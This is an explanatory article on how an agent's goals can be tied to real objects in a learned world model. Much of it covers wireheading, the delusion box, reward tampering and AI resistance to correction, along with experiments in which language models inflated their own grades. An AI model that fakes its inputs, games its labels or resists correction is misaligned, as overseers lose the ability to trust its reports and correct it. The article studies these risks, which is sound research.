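# How an agent's goals can be tied to real objects in its learned world model

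## What a learned world model is and what it means for a goal to be about something

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Many agents now learn how their surroundings work. They usually store what they learn in a neural network, a large set of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network's outputs fit its data. No part of the network is labeled as a person, a coin or a diamond. The agent's builders may still want it to have a goal about one of these things, so they need a way to tie the goal to the right part of what the agent has learned. Researchers have written about this problem since at least 2011. A similar problem arises in animals, which are born without knowing their mothers and soon come to want one mother in particular.

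### Agents and their models of the world

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "agent" to mean any person or thing that acts to reach a goal. The usual mathematical description divides time into steps. At each step the agent takes an action, such as turning a wheel, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. All the actions and observations so far make up the agent's history. The state of the environment includes everything that affects what happens next, and the agent typically observes only part of it. For example, a robot in a hallway receives an image of the hallway but not of the kitchen behind the wall, which is also part of the state.

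A world model is what an agent uses to predict what will happen, including things it cannot currently observe. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to before the field of artificial intelligence existed, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting. Zhu (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, noting that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Some also use it for a representation of the current state that cannot predict what an action would do. The predictive sense matters most for goals, because an agent with a goal has to compare what would follow from different actions.

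Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, illustrate the parts with a robot vacuum cleaner. The living room is the world, and a camera turns it into images, which are the network's input. The network represents something much simpler, the robot's position on a floor plan, which is enough to determine how the robot should move. The floor plan leaves out nearly everything about the room. The position is a latent variable, a quantity in a world model that the agent infers from observations but never observes directly.

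People rely on latent variables all the time. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) writes that he can't see his dogs but is confident they are in the kitchen, and that he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. An artificial agent can reach such conclusions by repeating two steps. It first uses its model to predict how the state has changed since the last time step. It then corrects the prediction with the new observation, raising the probability of the states that made the observation likely and lowering the probability of the rest. The resulting probabilities are the agent's belief state.

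### A goal written as a number

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can on average. That average is the expected utility of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it as a sum over outcomes, in which the probability of each outcome, given the action, multiplies the outcome's utility:

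EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The expected utility of an action is therefore the probability that John Smith will be healthy if the agent takes it.

Suppose a household robot has this goal and looks one day ahead. From its observations so far, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to Smith being healthy today and 0.3 to him being ill. It can wait or call a doctor. The two middle columns give invented probabilities that Smith will be healthy tomorrow.

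| Action | If he is healthy today | If he is ill today | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 |
| Call a doctor | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 |

The robot calls the doctor. Suppose that, before deciding, it hears a cough through the wall, and that its model gives a cough a probability of 0.1 if Smith is healthy and 0.6 if he is ill. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lowers the probability that he is healthy from 0.7 to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28. The expected utility of waiting drops to about 0.40 and that of calling a doctor to about 0.68, so the case for calling is stronger. The cough affects these values only by changing the robot's estimate of whether Smith is healthy. The robot's goal does not mention coughing, so silence from the next room has no value by itself.

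The robot doesn't directly observe anything the goal refers to. Its camera records colour values and its microphone records air pressure. Even when Smith stands in front of the camera, the robot has to infer from patches of colour that a person is there, that the person is Smith, and whether he looks well. A thermometer would only give it more evidence about his health. The goal also applies when Smith is in another city, beyond the range of the robot's sensors.

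### Models with labels and models without

The table was based on the assumption that the robot's model contains a variable for John Smith's health and that everyone knows which variable it is. A real designer may not be able to assume this.

In a hand-built model, the programmer puts such variables in and can name them. Hibbard uses chess as his example of an environment that designers know completely, whereas they know others only in part, like the physical world, or not at all. A chess program's memory has an entry for each piece and each square, so a programmer who wants the program to attack the opposing king can write a rule that refers to the king's entry. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, was also given its rules by programmers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the game engine could compute the exact position that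 would follow any legal move. Early researchers tried the same approach on less tidy subjects. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a tabletop, but, as Quanta Magazine recounts, such handcrafted models did not scale up to realistic settings.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game instead of being given the rules. One part of the system turns the observed board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Another takes the hidden state and a candidate move and produces the next hidden state. A third uses the hidden state to predict a promising move and the probable winner. The researchers trained all the parts together to predict moves, winners and rewards, and did not require the hidden state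 to match the real board. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at all three board games, although its hidden state, in the paper's words, "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". Some pattern in those numbers may track the king in chess, but it may be only partial or not exist at all, because training required only what helped to predict the course of play. MuZero could manage without a labelled king because its designers gave it the result of every game as a number. An agent meant to protect John Smith's health would not be given a number like that for his health.

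The same point applies to models other than MuZero. Zhu warns against confusing a learned representation with the underlying state of the environment, since the two need not correspond one to one. A fact about the house that people express in three words may be spread over thousands of numbers in the robot's network, and each of those numbers may help to encode other facts.

A world model's ontology is the kinds of things and states it contains. A chess program's ontology, for example, consists of pieces, squares and moves. A programmer who assigns utilities by hand, marking some states in the ontology as better than others, must understand the ontology. De Blanc observes that programmers will usually understand an ontology they designed, but may not understand one that the agent learned from experience.

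An agent can perform well even when its learned model is inaccurate. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three leading systems on three simple control problems: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a reaching arm. They called a model faithful if predicting inside the model gave the same result as letting the real system move and then encoding its new state, and if different real states always had different encodings. None of the systems solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully. Two of them earned high rewards although their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. On the cart problem, the predictions of systems that learned from images had diverged from the true trajectory by 30 control steps (0.6 seconds of simulated time). The researchers could recover positions from the learned representations quite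 well, but velocities less well. These environments are tiny, and the result may not carry over to larger systems, but it shows that an agent can do its task while representing only imprecisely the quantity that someone's goal is about.

Designers may not be able to avoid the difficulty by building agents with no world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not anyone built one in. They showed how to recover the model by repeatedly offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal the probabilities with which one state leads to another. These estimates are more accurate for agents that can handle longer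 sequences of sub-goals. The researchers also proved that the probabilities cannot be recovered in this way from agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action.

The proof assumes that the agent fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption. The proof also assumes that the agent already accepts goals stated in terms of the environment's states. For a goal about John Smith, this treats the whole problem of connecting the goal to him as already solved. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a capable agent to contain a world model, but it doesn't help us find what represents Smith in that model.

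Researchers disagree about how orderly such models are in practice. According to a September 2025 article in Quanta Magazine, today's language models learn "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb that may contradict one another. Its main example is a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan without having learned a coherent street map. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets, the model's performance collapsed. If a household robot's knowledge of people were similarly disconnected, there might be no single part of its world model that represented John Smith.

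### Three questions about John Smith

The referent of a specification or an internal representation is the thing in the world it stands for. The referent of the words "John Smith" in the robot's goal is a particular man. If all goes well, some structure in the robot's model has the same referent and connects the goal to him. This raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

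The designers write the goal before the robot has learned anything, so they cannot point to the structure in its model that represents John Smith, because that structure does not exist yet. They can only supply a specification (a description, examples or a test) and rely on some procedure to match it to the learned model later. This matching is called binding. The model may by then have one structure that responds to Smith's face, another for the name on his letters, and a third for a brother who looks like him. "Healthy" also needs binding, and may be the harder of the two, since people disagree about borderline cases. Hibbard assumes that the utility function comes with matching algorithms but does not work them out. The pointers problem is the wider question of what in the world or in an AI's model corresponds to the latent variables that people care about.

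To say that an agent cares about a structure in its world model means only that the structure affects how it ranks actions. A robot could predict Smith's movements very well, so as not to bump into him, while his health had no effect on anything it did. In Hibbard's design, binding the utility function to a structure makes the agent care about it, because the function takes its value from whatever it has been matched to. An agent whose behaviour comes entirely from training may have no separate utility function to bind. In that case, something in the training has to give Smith's health its weight. People evidently manage this somehow, and Hibbard thinks it reasonable to assume that they first learn models of their surroundings and then bind structures in them, "for example, our mothers", to their motivations.

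Hibbard expects agents in the physical world to keep learning indefinitely, and he allows that the binding may change as they do. A more severe possibility is what de Blanc named an ontological crisis, in which the agent replaces its world model and its old goal is no longer well defined in terms of the new one. Smaller changes can also do damage. Suppose that the designers found the variable for Smith's health by inspection and wrote its location into the utility function, and that further training then moved the variable elsewhere and used the old location for the temperature of his bath. The robot would still choose the action with the highest expected utility. The calculation would produce no error, because the arithmetic in the table works for any variable that takes the values 1 and 0.

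## Goals about observations and goals about the world

The designers could avoid finding Smith in the robot's model by defining the goal in terms of what the robot's sensors record. They could give Smith a thermometer and assign a utility of 1 whenever it shows a normal temperature. They know where the reading enters the program, so they don't need to bind the goal to anything in the model, and the goal stays well defined even if the robot later replaces its world model. But the robot can now get its utility either by keeping Smith well or by putting the thermometer in a glass of warm water.

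An observation-based utility function depends only on the agent's observations. A model-based utility function depends on states that the agent infers with its world model, such as Smith's health. An agent with an observation-based goal may still have an excellent world model, which it uses to predict what it will observe. The warm water raises the utility of an agent whose goal is about the reading, but for an agent whose goal is about Smith's health, it only makes the reading unreliable as evidence.

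### The delusion box

In 1954, Olds and Milner ran a wire into the pleasure centre of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. The rats neglected eating to keep pressing. Researchers now call it wireheading when an artificial agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the signal was meant to encourage.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would manipulate their own observations if they could. They imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent set its observations to whatever it likes. The box applies a function to each observation from the environment before the agent receives it. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

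Consider a reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility at each step is a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent can program it to show a reward of 1 at every step, so using it is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, because even in a world without a box the reward cannot exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

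P > P × r̄ + (1 − P), or equivalently P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects an average of 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure. The threshold is below 1 for any agent that gets less than the maximum reward from honest work, so enough evidence of a working box will always lead such an agent to use it.

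Ring and Orseau made similar arguments about two other agents. One has to bring about a certain string of observations, and its utility halves with every step of delay. If it can fake the string in three steps with the box but would need ten without it, it uses the box whenever P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128. The other gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to show something trivially predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility rises as it rules out possible environments, avoids constant use of the box, since it learns little from signals it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that this might be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard thought it too specialised, because people will want agents to do many things besides learning.

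Ring and Orseau assume that the agents are idealised planners with no limit on computation, and that they have already explored enough to be confident that the box exists. They also assume that nothing in the environment can damage the agents, so the agents have nothing to lose by using the box. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems.

They then dropped the assumption that the agent is invulnerable and let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only purpose was to keep its code intact, since only a change to the code could end its reward. Such an agent needs to fake only the reward, so it can keep watching the rest of the world for threats and would not necessarily become passive and harmless.

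### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard's reply, published in 2012, changed the input to the utility function. His agent computes utility in two steps. First, it uses its history h to find the most probable model of the environment, which is the program q with the highest value of P(h given q) × 2^(−length of q). The first factor measures how well the program explains the history, and the second favours short programs. For instance, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program one bit longer would have to give them twice that probability to score equally well.

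The model has internal states, which the agent cannot see. The agent therefore considers every sequence of internal states z that the model might have gone through, assigns each a utility, and takes the average:

u(h) = Σ P(z given h and q) × u(h, z), summed over all z

The history has to include the agent's actions, because they affect what its observations are evidence of. A thermometer reading of 37 degrees is evidence that Smith's temperature is normal if the robot put the thermometer in Smith's mouth, but not if the robot put it in warm water.

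Hibbard worked through an example with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of which is either 1 or 0. At every step they change as follows:

- r takes the value that s had one step earlier.
- v takes the value that r had one step earlier.
- s becomes 1 if r and v differed one step earlier and 0 if they were equal. This happens with probability 0.99, and otherwise s takes the opposite value.

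The agent's two observations normally show s and v. It also has a switch that works as a delusion box, letting the agent choose both observations itself while the switch is on. Its actions don't affect the three variables. At each step it makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

As long as the 1% event does not occur, the variables usually go round a cycle of seven steps:

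| Step | s (shown) | v (shown) | r (never shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent sees the same pair of values at steps 1 and 4, but r is 0 the first time and 1 the second. The agent can't determine r from its current observation alone, so it has to work it out from what came before.

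During training, the agent has a different utility function, which makes it explore. Two variables that are each 1 or 0 have only four combinations, so they cannot produce a cycle of seven, and the agent needs at least a third variable to explain what it sees. It also finds that if it turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle is usually at the position it would have reached anyway, so something other than the agent's observations must store that position. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence. A run of coincidences could still mislead the agent, but he argues that this is very unlikely after long training. When training ends, the description in the goal matches r in the learned model, and the agent switches to its real utility function.

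While the agent watches, it always knows r, because r is the value that s had one step earlier and the agent saw that value. Its guesses are always right and its expected utility is 1. Now suppose that it turns the switch on and leaves it on. At the first blind step it is still certain, since r copies the last value of s that it saw. At the second and third, r copies values of s that the agent did not see. It can calculate them from older values that it did see, but each has a 1% chance of having gone the other way, so its guess is right with probability 0.99. At the fourth blind step, the calculation starts from a value that may itself be wrong. The guess is right if neither 1% event occurred or if both did and cancelled out, which gives 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. The errors go on accumulating:

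| Blind step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct guess | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9802 | 0.9706 | 0.66 |

The probability eventually approaches 0.5, no better than chance. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) gives slightly different figures, 0.99 for an agent that watches and 0.5 for one that doesn't. His equations give exactly 1 for the watching agent, and 0.5 only as the limit for the blind one. With either set of figures, the agent does worse if it blinds itself, and Hibbard's Proposition 3 is that it will leave the switch off.

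The agent gains nothing from the fake observations. In its model, the observations are whatever the agent has chosen while the switch is on, so they are not evidence about r. The same agent would gain from them if it had an observation-based goal, such as a utility of 1 whenever its first observation is 1. Over a long run s is 1 half the time, so this agent would average 0.5 with the switch off and 1 with it on. By Ring and Orseau's formula, it would use the switch once it was two-thirds sure that the switch worked, and after training it would be almost certain.

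In Hibbard's other example, the goal is about a variable that the agent observes but has to predict one step ahead. The variable keeps its value for three steps out of every four and takes a random value on the fourth. An agent that observes the variable is always right on the three predictable steps and right half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that doesn't observe it.

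### Where the reply is weaker

Hibbard acknowledges that he has shown his result for two examples and has not proved it for a broad class of agents. In both, the agent's task is to guess, and better information always helps a guesser or at least does no harm. An agent with a goal about John Smith may gain nothing from better information. In the earlier table of the household robot's choices, calling a doctor was at least as good as waiting whether Smith was healthy or ill, so the robot would have called one whether or not it heard a cough through the wall.

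Looking becomes useful if one number in that table changes, so that an unnecessary visit lowers a healthy man's chance of being well tomorrow from 0.9 to 0.7. With a probability of 0.7 that Smith is healthy today, waiting has an expected utility of 0.69 and calling has 0.67, so the robot waits. If it could find out whether he was healthy before deciding, its expected utility would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, so looking is now worth 0.12. A model-based goal gives an agent a reason to observe the world only when what it sees could change what it does. But faking a thermometer reading doesn't help the agent in either case, because it knows that the reading is fake. Hibbard's design is therefore better at removing the incentive to use a delusion box than at making the agent keep observing.

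An agent has no reason to watch a deterministic world. If the 0.99 in Hibbard's example were 1, a blind agent could calculate r correctly forever, and its utility would be the same with the switch on or off. Hibbard points this out and answers that our universe is fundamentally random. However, the reason to watch can still be weak if the world is very predictable. A single blind step lowers his agent's expected utility by only 0.01, at the following step. If each observation lowered utility by 0.02, perhaps because it used energy, the agent would do better to skip some observations.

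The example also depends on "not observed" describing exactly one variable in the learned model. With two unobserved variables, the description would be ambiguous, and Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing. Even if the specification does match, a bad model can do harm. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

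### Tampering with the goal and with beliefs

According to Hibbard's Proposition 4, an agent that has no use for fake observations also has no reason to rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scores 1, provided that it judges future changes by its current utility function and makes them only for a strict improvement. Hibbard compares this to his own reasons for not taking an addictive drug. He cares about his health and his wife now, and he expects that addiction would make him stop caring about them.

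*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) strengthened this result. Its example is a chess-playing agent that discovers it can type a command to replace its utility function with the constant 1. If the agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, it types the command. If it judges the future by its present utility function but doesn't foresee how the command will change its play, it is indifferent and may type the command by accident. If it uses its present utility function and does foresee the effect, it refuses, because its future self would stop trying to win. Hibbard had shown that this last kind of agent has at least one optimal plan without self-modification. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that none of its optimal plans includes a self-modification that is harmful by its original utility function.

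The proof does not cover an agent that alters the chess program to report false wins, which is another form of the delusion box. The agent's refusal to change its utility function is also a drawback if the designers made a mistake in that function, because the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats both dangers as forms of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with either its reward function or the information that the function receives. It illustrates the first with a small grid where an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent uses these squares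 to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that the user would change it, avoids the user and collects rocks. The intended behaviour came from an agent that uses its current reward function but plans as if that function will never change. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

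In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the highest reward by covering all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area. Hibbard proposed, in the terms of Everitt and colleagues, basing the reward on the agent's belief state instead. This works in the grid because the agent can later clear the fakes from its lens, so a model trained to predict future observations predicts better if it keeps track of where the real diamonds are. If no future observation could reveal the real diamonds, that training would not encourage the model to represent them.

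The paper adds conditions that Hibbard's examples leave implicit. The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent may be able to earn reward by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets. Retraining can also change how the model encodes its beliefs, much as it moved the variable for Smith's health in the earlier example. If one model encodes 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor encodes it as (0.1, 0.9), a reward function that still uses the first number will favour the opposite behaviour.

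An agent that foresees such a change may try to preserve its old model, possibly by resisting further learning. It has no such motive if it plans assuming its current model will stay in use, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards can solve the problem of faked inputs under these conditions, but they leave open how to write a good reward function. In his book, Hibbard describes a similar motive to resist learning in his own design. Updating the model also updates the utility function computed from it, so an agent that maximises the current function might try to stop the updates.

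### What trained agents have done

These arguments are about agents that calculate the best plan, but most present-day systems get their behaviour from training, which strengthens whatever earned reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether training would lead to the same result. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward, which amounts to a very simple delusion box. In the second, it still graded its answer, but the grade had no effect and the reward came from an external score. In the third, it gave no grade.

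When Llama's own grades were its reward on the summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external scoring and no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. On that task, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades were the reward and by about 0.55 when the grades had no effect. The models were therefore already overconfident, and controlling the reward added roughly 0.37 to the gap. The gap was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so a model can wirehead while learning a task.

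Africa and Ting gave the models direct control of the reward, and the models could easily find high grades by chance. The experiment shows what behavior such a reward selects for, but not that either model understood it had a delusion box. Cutting the link between grade and reward removed these models' incentive to inflate their grades. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still do so to influence whether people deploy it.

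*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a case in which agents wireheaded even though it wasn't the best way to earn reward. The researchers used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train agents with a capped reward for relieving their internal needs. The agents could also give themselves this reward by resetting the signal it depended on. In both tasks they ended with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because it gives them the most utility, whereas these agents earned less reward than they could have. A utility function that makes doing the real task the best choice, as Hibbard's is meant to, may therefore not be enough for an agent that learns by trial and error. In these two tasks, a modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to make the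 agents solve the task again.

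## How a description picks out an object in a learned model

The description in Hibbard's example matched exactly one variable in the learned model, which he could expect because he had designed the environment. But a robot with a goal about John Smith has to pick out one man from everything it has learned about a town. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how words refer to particular things, and their answers correspond fairly closely to the methods available to a designer.

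### When a goal needs binding

Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designers know about the environment when they write the goal. If they know it completely, as with chess, they can program the model themselves and write the utility function in terms of its entries. If they know nothing about it, they can't write a model-based utility function, because they don't know what the model will contain. Binding is needed only in the middle case, which includes the physical world. Designers know that the world contains people and money, but it is too complex and changeable for them to program a model of it in advance.

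Hibbard argues that even a reward signal requires knowledge of the environment, because having a signal that accurately indicates what the agent should do already amounts to significant knowledge. A goal written in terms of observations has the same difficulty, since designers need some knowledge of the environment to say which observations would be good.

Hibbard lists many possible targets, including people in general and particular people, with their health, wealth and happiness. The list also includes businesses, with their buildings, equipment, employees, debts, earnings and reputations, as well as inflation, crop yields and concentrations of pollutants. A specification can be a text, an image, a sound, an animation, a table of numbers or a mathematical description. Designers might specify a person by combining a name and address with a physical description, photographs and recordings.

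He leaves the matching to research on recognising people and objects. His Proposition 1 is that the agent can compute its utility function in finite time if its model is of a suitable finite kind and the matching algorithm always halts, even if it sometimes finds no match. The proposition doesn't require the matches to be correct, so an algorithm that always returned Smith's brother would also qualify.

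In his 2015 book, Hibbard contrasts a self-driving car with an imagined AI that talks to everyone every day. Engineers compiled most of the car's model and supervised how it learned to recognise cyclists, so they could write a rule telling the car to wait for cyclists. The imagined AI's owner tells it to maximise profits. It learns a model of human society too large for anyone to understand, so nobody could write detailed safeguards into that model like the car's rule about cyclists.

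Mininger and Laird (2016) built a working matching procedure for a more limited setting, in which a robot has to work out which object a sentence refers to. The robot uses clues such as "the" or "a", pronouns and relative clauses, and first tries to match the phrase to its internal representation of an object it already knows. This requires a separate representation for each object, which a system like MuZero may not have.

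### Describing the target

Bertrand Russell held that people know some things by acquaintance and others by description. Putnam (2010) explains in *Reference and truth* that Russell limited acquaintance to sense data, such as a patch of colour in someone's visual field. In Russell's view, we know everything else, including other people, by description. A robot is in a similar position, since its designers know where the camera's values enter the program but not where the model represents Smith.

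On Russell's analysis, a phrase such as "the tenant of 12 Mill Lane" picks someone out only if exactly one person fits it. It fails if nobody fits or if more than one person does.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, defends a more flexible version. He imagines a detective who believes that one person committed a series of crimes and calls that person Jack the Ripper. The name refers to whoever did the things in the detective's account. If nobody did all of them, it can refer to whoever comes closest. The detective can also introduce several names together. If he suspects a couple, he can say what Jack did, what Jill did and how they are related, and the names refer to any pair of people who fit the whole account.

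A designer could specify Smith this way, as a tall, grey-haired former postman who lives at 12 Mill Lane. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* suggests something similar for diamonds. The programmers might not know where the model represents carbon, but they could write a program that searches the model for things bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. They would still need to understand the model well enough to guess how it would represent such an arrangement.

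Saul Kripke objected to description theories because people often refer to someone without knowing anything that singles that person out. Many people can talk about Richard Feynman even though all they could say about him is that he was a physicist. A description can also fit the wrong person. Suppose a robot is meant to look after Smith, described as the tall, grey-haired former postman who lives in a certain house. Smith then dyes his hair, and his brother, who is also a tall, grey-haired former postman, moves in. The brother now fits every part of the description and Smith misses one, so a robot that picks the closest fit will start looking after the brother. A longer description makes this mistake less likely, but gives the designers more details to get right.

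The robot also has to bind the words "postman" and "lives at" in the description. Lewis accepts that a description theory explains only how to get more reference from words that already refer to something.

### Tracing causes

Kripke proposed that a name refers through a chain of speakers. Someone first gives the name to a person, others learn it from earlier speakers, and each new speaker intends to use it for the same person. People who know almost nothing about Feynman can therefore still refer to him by name.

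Hilary Putnam applied a similar idea to words for kinds of stuff. He attacked two traditional assumptions, which Cohen (2008) sets out in *Putnam*. One is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and the other is that a word's meaning determines which things the word is true of. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, argued that these can't both be true, because people in identical psychological states can use the same word for different things. In his best-known example, a planet called Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, a person on Earth and their counterpart on Twin Earth have the same thoughts about what they both call "water", but each is talking about the liquid on their own planet.

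The same could happen with robots. Suppose two identical robots go to different towns and each meets a different man called John Smith. By coincidence the men look and behave alike, and the two networks end up with the same numbers. An engineer could find the structure for Smith in either network, but could not tell from the numbers which man it stood for, because that depends on which man the robot has been dealing with. Binding therefore connects a specification only to a structure in the model, and facts outside the robot determine which man that structure stands for.

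A designer can put causes into the specification, for example by asking for the man whose face produced certain photographs. Arbital considers specifying diamonds as "the causes of pictures of diamonds". This only works if a program can find causes in the model. Hibbard's example agent learns a dynamic Bayesian network, which sets out how each variable depends on others from one time step to the next, so a program could trace an observation back to what produced it. An arbitrary computer program that predicts the camera's images well may not have a structure that can be searched this way.

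The weakness of causal specifications is that everything has many causes. Smith, his jacket, the photographer and the camera all helped produce the photograph. To single out Smith, the designer has to add that the target is the man in the picture, which is again a description. Lewis recommends such mixtures. He thinks causal theories of reference work often but not always, and he prefers descriptions that are largely about causes.

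Arbital also warns that a very advanced agent might come to believe that a distant superintelligence was simulating many agents just like it. It would then think the most probable cause of its pictures was whatever that superintelligence had chosen, and its goal would refer to that.

### Teaching by example

The third method is to show the agent cases that count and cases that don't, and let it work out what the first group has in common. Philosophers use the term "ostension" for teaching a word by pointing. W. V. Quine objected that someone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at a brief stage in its life, so the gesture alone doesn't settle what the word means.

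Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes an AI that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To train it, one person places objects on the pedestal, and another watches and labels the strawberries by pressing a button. Each strawberry causes an image in the second person's eye, which leads to a judgement and then a button press. The labels therefore fit "a strawberry is on the pedestal", but they also fit "the person thinks that a strawberry is on the pedestal" and "something presses the button". An AI that learned the second description could use a convincing plastic strawberry, and one that learned the third could build a small robot to press the button.

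The unintended ideas may even fit the labels better. If the person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, an idea about what makes the button go down can explain the label, but nothing about strawberries can. Arbital's general claim is that once the AI understands the things later in the causal chain, they predict the labels at least as well as the things earlier in it.

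John Smith's medical record has the same advantage over John Smith himself. Suppose a nurse labels 100 days as healthy or not by reading the record, and a laboratory mix-up made the record wrong for three of those days.

| Number of days | Smith | Record | Nurse's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 37 | ill | ill | ill |
| 3 | ill | healthy | healthy |

The explanation that the label follows Smith's health fits 97 of the 100 days, and the explanation that it follows the record fits all 100. Even if the learner allows for random mistakes on 3% of days, the health explanation gives these labels a probability of 0.97^97 × 0.03^3, or about 1.4 in a million. The record explanation gives them a probability of 1. Hibbard's scoring halves an explanation's score for each extra bit of length, so the record explanation scores higher unless it is at least 20 bits longer.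 If the nurse labels 200 days with the same rate of mistakes, that threshold rises to 39 bits, so collecting more examples of the same quality makes the problem worse.

Perfect labelling would remove the record's advantage, but the two ideas would then fit equally well. The shorter one would be chosen, and it might not be the one about Smith.

A photograph can replace the man in a similar way. If the designers teach the robot who Smith is by holding photographs up to its camera, every positive example contains a picture of Smith rather than Smith himself. "A picture of Smith is in view" fits all of them, so a robot that was meant to keep him safely at home could display his picture there instead. *Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses an agent that learns bridge-building from examples and then plays a video of bridge-building to its own camera. The trainers could add such tricks as negative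 examples, but only the ones they can think of.

Arbital considers several remedies. A conservative agent would stay close to the examples, such as by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Another agent could ask the designers which idea they meant, but it would have to ask in words. If it experimented instead, it could press the button itself and receive a positive label, which would seem to confirm the wrong idea. Designers could also prohibit the learned concept from depending on the labeller, but the agent might then learn a very complicated property of the object that amounted to "would fool the labeller". Arbital does not consider the problem hopeless, and suggests testing possible solutions on small models in which the labeller makes regular mistakes and the agent can reach the button.

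### Why structure is not enough

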